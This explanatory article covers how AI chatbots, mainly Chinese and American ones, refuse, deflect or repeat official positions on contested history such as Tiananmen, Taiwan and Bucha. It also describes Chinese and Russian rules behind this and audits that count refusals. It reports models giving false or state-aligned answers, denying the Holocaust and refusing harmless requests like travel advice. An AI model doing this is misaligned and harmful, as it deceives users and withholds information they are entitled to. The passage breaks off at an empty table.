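# How AI models from different countries answer or refuse questions about contested political history

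## Refusals, historical disputes and where a model's silence can come from

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. Many people now use them to look things up, including history. Which company built the model can matter a good deal when the question is about a massacre that a government does not want remembered, or a territory that two governments claim, though it hardly matters for a question such as when the Ming dynasty fell. Researchers therefore often sort models by developer country, meaning the country where the organisation that built the model has its headquarters.

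### One question and the replies it can get

In June 1989, soldiers shot and killed hundreds and possibly thousands of demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Won’t Address Tiananmen. Here’s What to Know* (2025). Jianli Yang, who survived the killings, and Deyu Wang, a younger scholar, asked four chatbots for an account of the events in about 1,000 words and published the responses in an opinion piece, Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025). Two American chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, gave full answers, describing a peaceful, student-led demonstration for political reform followed by a brutal crackdown. Two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, both replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

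That reply is a refusal, meaning it openly declines to answer. The term also covers error messages and canned text, so the DeepSeek line counts as one even though it invites the user to change the subject.

A deflection avoids the question without openly declining to answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, gives an example in which DeepSeek was asked twice why Zhang Zhan, a Chinese journalist who had documented the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. DeepSeek gave two nearly identical replies about China's independent judiciary and the dangers of disinformation, and neither contained her name. A model could also deflect a question about Tiananmen by writing a paragraph on the value of social stability.

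Omissions are harder to spot than refusals. A reply about the 1989 Tiananmen protests might accurately describe the students, their hunger strike and their demands, then move on to the economic growth of the 1990s without mentioning the killings. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call this soft censorship, citing a portrait of Joseph Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. Someone new to the subject has no way of noticing the gap, which is one reason counts of refusals miss much of what matters.

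Other replies are false. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. They also record a less flagrant case, in which a model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng disputed the question, answering that no official information in China showed that he was a democracy activist.

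Finally, a model may give the official position, meaning a government's own account of an event or territory as stated in its documents or state media. In 1989, for example, the Chinese government said that the army had put down a counter-revolutionary riot. It states its position on Taiwan in a set phrase, which some models repeat. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the background of the Taiwanese independence movement, and the reply began, "Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times". A model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, used nearly the same words in a test described by Lingua Sinica, a publication of the China Media Project. The sentence "The Chinese government says that Taiwan is part of China" is true and useful to a reader, but a model that leaves out the attribution presents one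 side's position as fact.

### What people are disputing

A chatbot that declines to take sides sounds fair, and sometimes it is. It depends on what sort of dispute the question belongs to.

The Chinese government suppresses discussion of the Tiananmen killings, which are well documented. A good answer admits the open questions, above all the number of dead. But there is no rival body of evidence that the shooting did not happen, so a model that declines to say whether it did is withholding a fact. The killings at Bucha are a similar case. Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in and around this town near Kyiv in March 2022, and the Russian government says that Ukraine staged the scenes. Because the Russian government loudly denies the killings, while the Chinese government mostly stays silent about Tiananmen, a bad answer about Bucha is more likely to present the evidence and the denial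 as two views, which sounds neutral but is misleading.

Disputed sovereignty is different because a neutral answer can also be complete. Global Voices' *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025) explains that Beijing considers Taiwan a breakaway province, while Taiwan regards itself as a sovereign nation with its own government, military and currency. In one answer in that article, a chatbot distinguished the island's de facto independence from its disputed legal status. A reply of this kind says who governs the island, who claims it and on what grounds, and it can give readers what they need without a verdict. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan at all leaves out this information.

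Neutrality on a territorial dispute can require more than presenting both sides' claims. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United Nations General Assembly called on states not to recognise the change, so an answer that gives only a Russian view and a Ukrainian view leaves out the position of most countries. Even the choice of name can favour one side, as when an answer uses only Dokdo or only Takeshima for the islets that South Korea controls under the first name and Japan claims under the second.

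In disputes over interpretation or naming, the parties may agree on most of the events but disagree about what to call them. Famine killed millions of people in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933. Ukraine calls it genocide and Russia rejects the term. Historians disagree about whether Stalin's government meant to destroy Ukrainians as a group, which matters because intent is part of the legal definition. A model can decline to choose the word and still tell the reader nearly everything if it reports the deaths, the grain seizures and the argument over intent, but not if it uses the dispute over the word as a reason to leave out the deaths.

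A single topic often raises questions of both fact and naming. Whether China held Uyghurs in camps in Xinjiang is a question of fact, while whether its treatment of them amounts to genocide is a question of naming. A response from Alibaba's model Qwen to Reporters Without Borders described reports of concentration camps as "baseless speculation", which goes well beyond avoiding a word because it rejects a factual claim.

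Pan and Xu also find that Chinese censorship varies by subject. The authorities completely suppress some information, such as news of protests and dissidents. They allow discussion of other subjects, including Taiwan and ethnic minorities, but censor views that depart from the government's. A model that followed this pattern would tend to refuse questions about a dissident but repeat the official position on Taiwan. The way a model avoids a question may therefore depend as much on how the state censors that subject as on the model itself.

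### How a model is made and served

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) briefly describes how training sets those numbers and what surrounds them in a finished product. An answer about Tiananmen can be shaped at four points between training and the finished product.

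In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to better predict each next token. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole body of text. The model thus learns the continuations that are common in that text. If the text rarely mentions an event, errors about it add little to the average penalty, so training does little to correct them. A government's phrase about a territory becomes a likely continuation if it appears thousands of times.

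Developers also choose what goes into the training data. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes the usual filtering tools. Lists of keywords and blocked websites can remove text about a particular event, and trained classifiers can remove something as abstract as a viewpoint. These tools serve ordinary purposes, such as removing pornography and private data. A state can also affect the training data without pressuring any developer, because developers in any country can't collect text that its censors have removed from the public web.

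Pre-training yields a program that continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of good replies, then typically has people compare pairs of replies, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some developers replace many of the human comparisons with written principles. Developers use this process to teach models to decline requests for bomb-making instructions, and teaching them to decline questions about 1989 would work the same way, with different examples and preferences.

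Ball and Hackemann call the changes made in post-training shallower than those of pre-training, since further training can remove them. Lin warns against picturing a neutral model behind a detachable mask, because post-training alters the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and the pre-training text already had its own slants and gaps. Both can be right, since a model whose refusal has been trained away may then give a one-sided account.

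A model's silence can come from the instructions of the operator, meaning whoever runs the service, which is often but not always the developer. Most operators put hidden text, called the system prompt, before every conversation to set the assistant's role and limits. It might tell the model to avoid politics or to use a particular government's place names. Many services also run web searches and add the results to the question, so the choice of search engine can shape an answer.

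**Service filters.** A service filter is software around the model that blocks or replaces questions or answers. It may check the question before the model receives it, the reply afterwards, or both. Because chatbots show text as they generate it, users sometimes see a filter delete a reply. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, describes DeepSeek's app typing out information about the Tiananmen massacre, then deleting it and showing the line about its "current scope". When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole text vanished when the letters "Liu" appeared. In both cases, the model had begun to answer and something else removed the answer. Filters can also affect more than a single reply. Pan and Xu note that certain questions make Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic and erase the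 conversation.

### What travels with the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. The effects of pre-training and post-training come with the download because they are stored in the weights. The operator's instructions and the service filters stay on the operator's computers, although a developer may include a default system prompt, which the user can change. The estimates of effort in the table follow Ball and Hackemann.

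| Where the answer takes shape | Who controls it | Travels with downloaded weights? | What changing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Developer | Yes | The full training pipeline and very large computing resources |
| Post-training | Developer, then anyone who trains the model further | Yes | The weights and moderate to high computing resources |
| Operator's instructions | Whoever runs the service | No, apart from editable defaults | Access to the running system, often just an edit to a text |
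| Service filters | Whoever runs the service | No | Access to the running system and at most moderate computing resources |

The name "DeepSeek" may therefore mean the company's own app, the same weights on an American firm's servers with different instructions and no political filter, or a fine-tuned version, which is a copy that someone has trained further. Naseh and colleagues got both the recitation on Taiwan and a flat refusal to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square from the downloadable R1, so neither response depended on a filter in DeepSeek's app.

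Meyer ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, and it did answer a question about the massacre. That answer is only weak evidence that R1's own weights are uncensored, because the small versions are different models. They come from the Qwen family and from Llama, the family made by the American company Meta, and DeepSeek trained them to reproduce R1's abilities.

A refusal also doesn't show that the model lacks the information, as Phil Hackemann points out in *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an article from LMU Munich. Models pick each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different replies on different tries. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) reason that if a model usually refuses or states falsehoods but occasionally answers correctly, the information must be in its weights and training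 must be holding it back. They apply this to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on Tiananmen among other subjects. Their work is a reason to be cautious about the statement in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The test can't show that information is missing, however, because a model that never answers correctly may have been thoroughly trained to withhold it.

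### What an audit can observe

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from audits, studies that test models from outside by asking a fixed set of questions and scoring the replies. The auditors choose the wording and the languages, and usually ask each question more than once because replies can vary by chance. They then sort the replies by hand, by searching for stock phrases, or with a judge model, a language model that classifies or scores other models' replies. They also choose how to access the model. Many audits use the API, the interface through which other software reaches a model, and Pan and Xu caution that their own API results may not match what people see in the app.

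Auditors see only a model's replies, but they can sometimes guess from the form of a refusal what caused it. Noels and colleagues divide refusals into error messages, canned refusals (the same text in answer to clearly different questions) and generated refusals, whose wording varies. They assume that errors and canned text come from moderation rules outside the model, and that generated refusals come from its training.

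This rule of thumb is sensible, but it can fail. A writer for The Spectator Australia asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the square and saw the "current scope" line replace an answer. The next question got a different reply: "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Naseh and colleagues received that sentence, word for word, from the downloadable model, so training alone can evidently produce it even though it looks canned. Lin concludes that outsiders cannot separate the weights' contribution from the filter's in closed models, whose weights only the company can inspect.

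The developer's reasons are even harder to determine. A Chinese company may be following the state rules for such services, or it may be blocking far more than they require out of caution. Its filter may also be cruder than anyone intended. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They guess that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal, but the reply alone can't confirm this.

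False answers raise the same problem, and researchers handle them differently. Pan and Xu treat a completely inaccurate reply as a sign of censorship, though they acknowledge that it may be a hallucination, a claim the model confidently makes up because its training data had little on the subject. Noels and colleagues exclude hallucinations from their refusal counts because they think a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. A reply that falsely describes Liu Xiaobo as a nuclear scientist would therefore count as evidence of censorship in the first study and be excluded from the refusal count in the second.

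Researchers also define "censorship" differently. Pan and Xu mean restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out, though they add that their comparison of models cannot prove that regulation caused the differences. Noels and colleagues do not require intent, because they find it often impossible to assess. Naseh and colleagues use "local censorship" for cases where R1 avoids a question that the models in a comparison group answer, so the result depends on which models are in the group.

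The companies could settle some of this by disclosing their data sources and moderation policies. Reporters Without Borders asked the makers of the three chatbots it tested about both. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer, and an Alibaba spokesperson said the company was working to "explore and build governance capabilities".

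## What governments require models to say and withhold

China regulates what chatbots may generate in far more detail than Russia, the United States or France do, and even specifies the percentage of test questions that a model must refuse. But its general rules for chatbots set out broad categories of forbidden content without naming the Tiananmen killings or any other historical event, so companies have to work out which answers about history are forbidden.

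### China's Interim Measures

China's main regulation is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. Its official aims, listed in Article 1, are to promote the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations.

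Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses these services to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve ideals promoted by the Communist Party, including prosperity, democracy and patriotism. It also bans content such as incitement to subversion or separatism, anything that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability, and "fake and harmful information". Many answers about history could fall under one of these bans. An account of soldiers shooting demonstrators might count as harming the nation's image, and a sentence calling Taiwan a country might count as separatism.

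The same article requires providers to make generated content more accurate, and Article 7 calls for training data that is true and objective. The Measures have no rule for cases where an accurate answer harms the nation's image.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Filtering the service and changing the model's weights are therefore both ordinary ways to comply.

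Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The April 2023 draft required every provider to complete an assessment before launch (Library of Congress, 2023), while the final text requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The final wording is narrower, but a chatbot that will discuss politics with anyone seems to fit it easily.

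Article 21 leaves penalties mainly to older laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to make corrections by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, and the worst cases can lead to criminal prosecution.

### How the test-question banks work

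TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) explains how to turn a phrase like "harming the nation's image" into questions for testing a model. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and its document, numbered TC260-003, tells providers to carry out the assessment when they file and to submit the report. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) followed as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction ties it to filing and registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped to draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped with the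 second.

The procedure starts from a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven concern the rights of other people, and two apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider then writes three "banks" of questions, one to test whether generated content is acceptable, one of questions the model should refuse, and one of questions it should not refuse. The numbers are the same in both documents.

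| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each other risk | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies contain none of the 31 risks |
| Should refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks, at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
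| Should not refuse | 500 | 13 subjects, at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions sampled from the bank of forbidden questions, and no more than 15 of 300 sampled from the bank of permitted ones. Providers should update the forbidden bank at least once a month. They also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each political risk, and should update it weekly. For the content test, providers have human reviewers check one sample and use keywords or classifiers to check another.

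The subjects a model should not refuse to discuss include China's political system, its ethnic groups, its history and its "heroic martyrs", the people the state honours for dying in its service. Chinese models often decline questions about these subjects, but the state wants chatbots to discuss Chinese history. Both documents also require a service to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

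A question about June 1989 could belong in either bank. It is about history, which belongs in the "should not refuse" bank, but a truthful answer may harm the nation's image, which belongs in the refusal bank. Neither document specifies which applies, so the provider, which writes both banks, decides. Wrongly answering is riskier for the provider than wrongly refusing. A forbidden answer can bring an order from the regulator, whereas an unnecessary refusal uses up part of a 5% allowance, and only if the provider has put the question in the "should not refuse" bank.

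The allowance also means that a model could refuse every history question in the bank and still pass. Suppose a provider writes 500 questions that the model should not refuse and makes only 20 of them about history, the minimum. A model that refuses all 20 and answers everything else has a refusal rate of 4%. In a random sample of 300 questions, it will refuse 12 on average and stay within the limit of 15 about 19 times in 20.

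A model that gives the official position passes every test. For example, a reply that recites the government's account of Taiwan is not a refusal and is unlikely to contain any of the political risks. It may also be more likely to meet the accuracy requirement, because both documents define accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception".

Both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. On a plain reading, this means a provider can't pass the content test by adding a strict service filter to an unrestrained model. The model's own output must be acceptable in at least nine replies out of ten. The surest way to achieve that is post-training, whose effects remain in the weights when people download them. The 2025 standard recommends this approach, suggesting that developers optimise the model with a bank of risky questions and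 then retest it.

The requirements for pre-training text are stricter. Providers must sample each source, such as a website or data supplier, and drop it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, reviewers check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of those must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable. Developers who use foreign text must balance it with domestic text in a "reasonable" proportion, which neither document specifies. TC260 also barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The training-data section of the 2025 standard doesn't repeat that ban, though the filtering requirement probably covers much of the same material.

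Both documents also require providers to watch what users type. Under the 2024 version, providers were to take steps such as suspending the service if a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the number of violations, as long as they announce the rule.

These requirements may be looser in practice than on paper. Providers can do the assessment themselves, although under the 2024 document three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. The American translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so fast.

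### Registrations and campaigns

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed their filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration with local offices, meant for products that call a model someone else has already filed. These products must show users the model's name and filing number. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals don't include failed applications or record what companies had to change before they passed.

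The regulator also runs enforcement campaigns. On 30 April 2025 it announced a three-month, two-phase campaign against the abuse of AI technology, with the stated aims of standardising AI services, promoting orderly development and protecting citizens' rights (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign “Clear and Bright”*). The state-run China Daily reported that by 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 violations involving AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and taken action against 3,700 accounts (Jiang, 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*).

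That campaign mainly targeted deepfakes, cloned voices and unlabelled AI content. It had little to do with history, and Jiang mentions no company that got into trouble over a chatbot's answer about the past. Two details are more relevant. The authorities in Shanghai also pursued unregistered AI services, as TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) describes. In Zhejiang province, Jiang writes, platforms intercepted more than 25.5 million pieces of illegal information and queries. The word "queries" suggests that platforms were blocking some of what users asked as well as what they posted.

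On 30 April 2026, China began a four-month campaign against improper AI content. It covers the registration and safety review of AI models and the security of their training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The state news agency lists disinformation, harm to minors and the distortion of traditional culture and classic literature among the campaign's targets, but not contested political history.

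### Services that Chinese companies offer only abroad

Article 2 of the Measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore don't cover a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only in Brazil, or one offered only in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. TC260 included the same limit in its definition of a generative AI service. The 2025 standard omits the territorial wording, but this probably changes nothing, because the standard supports a filing system that the Measures created.

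If a foreign service that reaches users in mainland China breaks the rules, under Article 20 the CAC asks other authorities to take "technical measures", which would normally mean blocking the service.

The Measures may still affect users outside the territory they cover. A developer that offers the same model at home and abroad has to prepare it for the home rules, unless it pays to train and maintain a second version. The Measures don't mention publishing weights, so a foreign user who downloads a Chinese model may get answers influenced by a rule that doesn't apply to that user.

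### Russia: speech laws, a complaint about silence and the 2026 AI law

Russia long relied on laws written for human speakers. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it made spreading "knowingly false information" about its armed forces a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison in the gravest cases. A companion law punishes "discrediting" the army. Officials said both laws were meant to protect soldiers from disinformation. In practice, a statement can count as false because it contradicts the Defence Ministry. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killings at Bucha.

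Other Russian laws protect the official account of the Second World War. Since 2014 the criminal code has punished people who deny facts established at Nuremberg, the postwar trial of Nazi leaders, or who spread knowingly false information about what the Soviet Union did during the war. A court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin under this article in 2016 for reposting a text that stated that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September. A 2021 law also bans publicly equating the Soviet Union's role in the war with Nazi Germany's, or denying that the Soviet people played the decisive part in defeating Germany. The government says it is defending "historical truth", a duty that constitutional amendments gave the state in 2020.

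It isn't clear how a court would apply the word "knowingly" to a chatbot, so refusing to discuss Bucha at all looks like the cautious choice for a Russian company.

In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council, complained that Russian AI assistants would not answer questions about Bucha or Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims. His objection is easy to understand, since an assistant that declines to answer doesn't pass on the government's account. Companies risked prosecution if their assistants' answers followed the evidence and complaints like Fadeyev's if the assistants refused, and they could avoid both only by giving the official position.

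Russia's AI law, signed on 26 July 2026, could reward that third kind of answer. Federal Law No. 243-FZ covers "large foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters. Its stated objectives are state support for research, safety together with technological independence, and the competitiveness of Russian AI, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The law creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national", and both require the developer to be a Russian company. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains this as at least 50% Russian-owned. For either status, the model must also process queries and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and comply with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

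A sovereign model must be entirely the work of a Russian developer, while a national model may include foreign components under an open licence. This exception is useful in Russia, where several leading models build on Chinese ones.

A presidential decree of November 2022 lists the values, including patriotism and service to the Fatherland. It also lists "historical memory", so the check could affect answers about the past. The law left the procedure to the government. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) outlines an early plan to turn the values into a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and have accredited laboratories run it. The laboratories would also try to get around the model's safeguards, and the Ministry of Digital Development would make the final decision.

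The ministry has since drafted the rules. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reported on 30 November that the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences alone would do the testing, at the state's expense. Developers would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to its API. The institute would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using judge models. TV Rain also recalls the reason President Vladimir Putin gave, that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly suggests those values to other people.

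Some parts of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The obligations for developers of sovereign and national models start on 1 March 2027, and the testing rules are planned for the same date. From then on, the government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models, and according to the bill's explanatory note it will start with state information systems. Systems that already use another model by 1 March 2027 have until 1 September 2032 to switch, provided they keep their data in Russia.

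The values check is voluntary and opens the way to state support and government contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), which relies on the newspaper Vedomosti. The law doesn't prohibit other models, including foreign ones, and sl.legal notes that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties for violating it. Whether the check stays voluntary in practice will depend on how many uses the government reserves, and developers that sell mainly to ministries and state companies may soon have no real choice but to take it.

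### American purchasing rules and European bans on Holocaust denial

The United States has no law on what a chatbot may tell the public about history, and the First Amendment would make one very hard to defend. But the federal government can decide which models it buys. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes giving priority to historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

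The order's stated reason is that ideological bias makes answers less reliable. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Agencies enforce the principles through contracts, and a vendor that loses its contract for breaking them may have to pay for the model's removal. The only ideology the order names as an example of dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", so its idea of neutrality has a political slant. But it binds agencies and their suppliers, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

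The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could have a broader effect. An executive order of December 2025 required it to explain how the existing ban on deception applies to AI, and when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026. Policy statements explain how an agency interprets the law but create no new offences, so even a final version would affect chatbots mainly through the cases the FTC then brought.

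Several European countries punish Holocaust denial. In Germany, denying the Holocaust in public can bring up to five years in prison. In France, contesting the Nazi crimes against humanity has been an offence since 1990, with a maximum penalty of one year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Governments say these laws guard against antisemitism and protect the victims' dignity.

French prosecutors have already begun investigating a chatbot's output under this offence. In November 2025 Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told an X user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass killing. This is a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Paris prosecutor's office added the reply to an existing investigation of X. Later replies from Grok acknowledged the error and pointed to the evidence for the killings. The investigation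 does not establish that anyone committed a crime. The case also raises the question of who is legally responsible for text that a model generates, which Article 9 of the Chinese Measures answers explicitly.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | How the state enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures and standards | Bans broad political categories of content and sets targets for refusals | Providers serving the public in mainland China | Filing, inspections, correction orders, suspension, prosecution |
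| Russia: laws on the army and the Second World War | Ban statements that contradict the official account | Anyone who speaks publicly | Fines and prison |
| Russia: Law No. 243-FZ | Requires conformity with Russian law and traditional values | Developers who want sovereign or national status | Access to support and reserved markets, with no specific penalties so far |
| United States: order of July 2025 | Requires truthful and ideologically neutral models | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Ending the contract |
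| United States: FTC proposal of July 2026 | Would explain how the ban on deception applies to AI | Nobody directly while it is a proposal | Cases under existing law |
| France: law on Holocaust denial | Bans contesting Nazi crimes against humanity | Anyone who publishes in France | Criminal prosecution |

French and Russian criminal laws both punish some statements about the past, and the Russian article of 2014 also invokes Nuremberg. A sceptic could fairly argue that a state with the power to outlaw a false account of history can later outlaw a true one. Still, a chatbot's answers about Auschwitz comply with French law if they follow the evidence, while answers that follow the evidence about Bucha break Russian law as the courts apply it.

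Of these rules, only the Chinese standards set a numerical requirement for refusals. A full and accurate answer complies with the French ban, so models don't have to refuse. Under the American order, a flat refusal to describe a documented massacre would be a poor answer at best. It is unclear whether the Russian values check will favor answers or refusals, because the institute's test tasks are not yet known.

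### From a legal text to a model's answer

Laws and standards are good evidence of the risks a company faces. They explain why a Chinese developer might train its model to refuse questions instead of relying on a filter, and why a Russian developer might have its model decline to answer questions about Bucha rather than answer them honestly.

Government requirements are weak evidence of why a particular model refused a particular question. The Chinese documents don't list forbidden events, and providers write their own question banks, so an outsider can't look up whether one includes the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Some refusals even violate the requirements. A service must answer ordinary questions, so DeepSeek almost certainly broke the rules when it refused to give travel advice about the Great Wall.

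Fadeyev complained about silent Russian assistants two years before Russia had an AI law, so that law can't have caused the silence. For China, refusal rates from before and after August 2023 would be better evidence of Article 4's effect than its wording is, although companies had older censorship rules to follow and changed much else about their models over the same period.

Russia's draft rules provide for publishing the test tasks, at most once a year. China has published no equivalent. If Russia does publish them, anyone could put the same questions to a Russian model that passed and to a foreign model that never took the test, and compare the answers.

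## Audits that count refusals by developer country

The most direct way to compare models from different countries is to ask them all the same questions and count the refusals. Two large audits have done this. Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, asked Chinese and American models about Chinese politics in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. Noels and colleagues, of Ghent University in Belgium, asked models from five countries about more than 2,000 political figures. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the Chinese-language questions in Pan and Xu's audit and about 1% of all questions in the Ghent audit. The audits used different versions of DeepSeek, but the choice of questions probably explains more of the difference, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was asked.

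### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Every question has the form "Please tell me about ...". The subjects include the 1989 killings and the 1959 Tibetan uprising, but also the journalist Gao Yu, a protest over lead poisoning in Jiangsu province and a boycott of the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*. Most are on the list because the Chinese state has censored them or has reason to dislike them, so the results show how models handle sensitive questions about China and are little evidence of how they handle history in general.

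The four Chinese models were 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The five others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, and an "uncensored" fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so "non-Chinese" here means American. The researchers held 100 conversations with each model, asking all the questions in a new random order each time, which produced 14,500 replies per model in each language (fewer for Ernie Bot). They also repeated the exercise at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, and found almost no difference. Ernie Bot's refusal rate stayed between 31.7% and 32.0% at three settings.

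### How a keyword search finds a refusal

To avoid reading every reply, Pan and Xu had people identify phrases that recur in non-answers, then searched for those phrases automatically. Their list includes the Chinese for "sorry", "I am unable", "I cannot", "I do not have" and "I do not know". They combined it with a limit of 100 characters, presumably so that a long answer containing an apology would not count as a refusal. They translated English replies into Chinese so that the same list would work for both languages. Anyone can check how the method works, and its results matched those of human readers and of judge models more than 90% of the time.

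The phrase search misses long lectures that never reach the question and evasions that contain no apology. For example, Ernie Bot's suggestion to change the topic and start again contains none of the phrases the researchers list. *Refusal Steering* (2025) cites similar replies from Chinese models, including changes of subject and recitals of the official position, as a reason to use a judge model instead of pattern matching.

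The search also counts an honest "I do not know" as a refusal. This may explain why the "uncensored" Llama 2, which is meant to refuse less than the ordinary version, had a higher measured refusal rate (2.8% against 1.3%). The difference is too small to mean much, but at such low rates the search may be counting admissions of ignorance and stray apologies as much as refusals.

### Refusals, short answers and wrong answers

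The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. A range shows that the result varied with the temperature setting. Pan and Xu did not score the accuracy of the Llama models, which sometimes replied in English.

| Model | Developer country and year | Refusals | Average length in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
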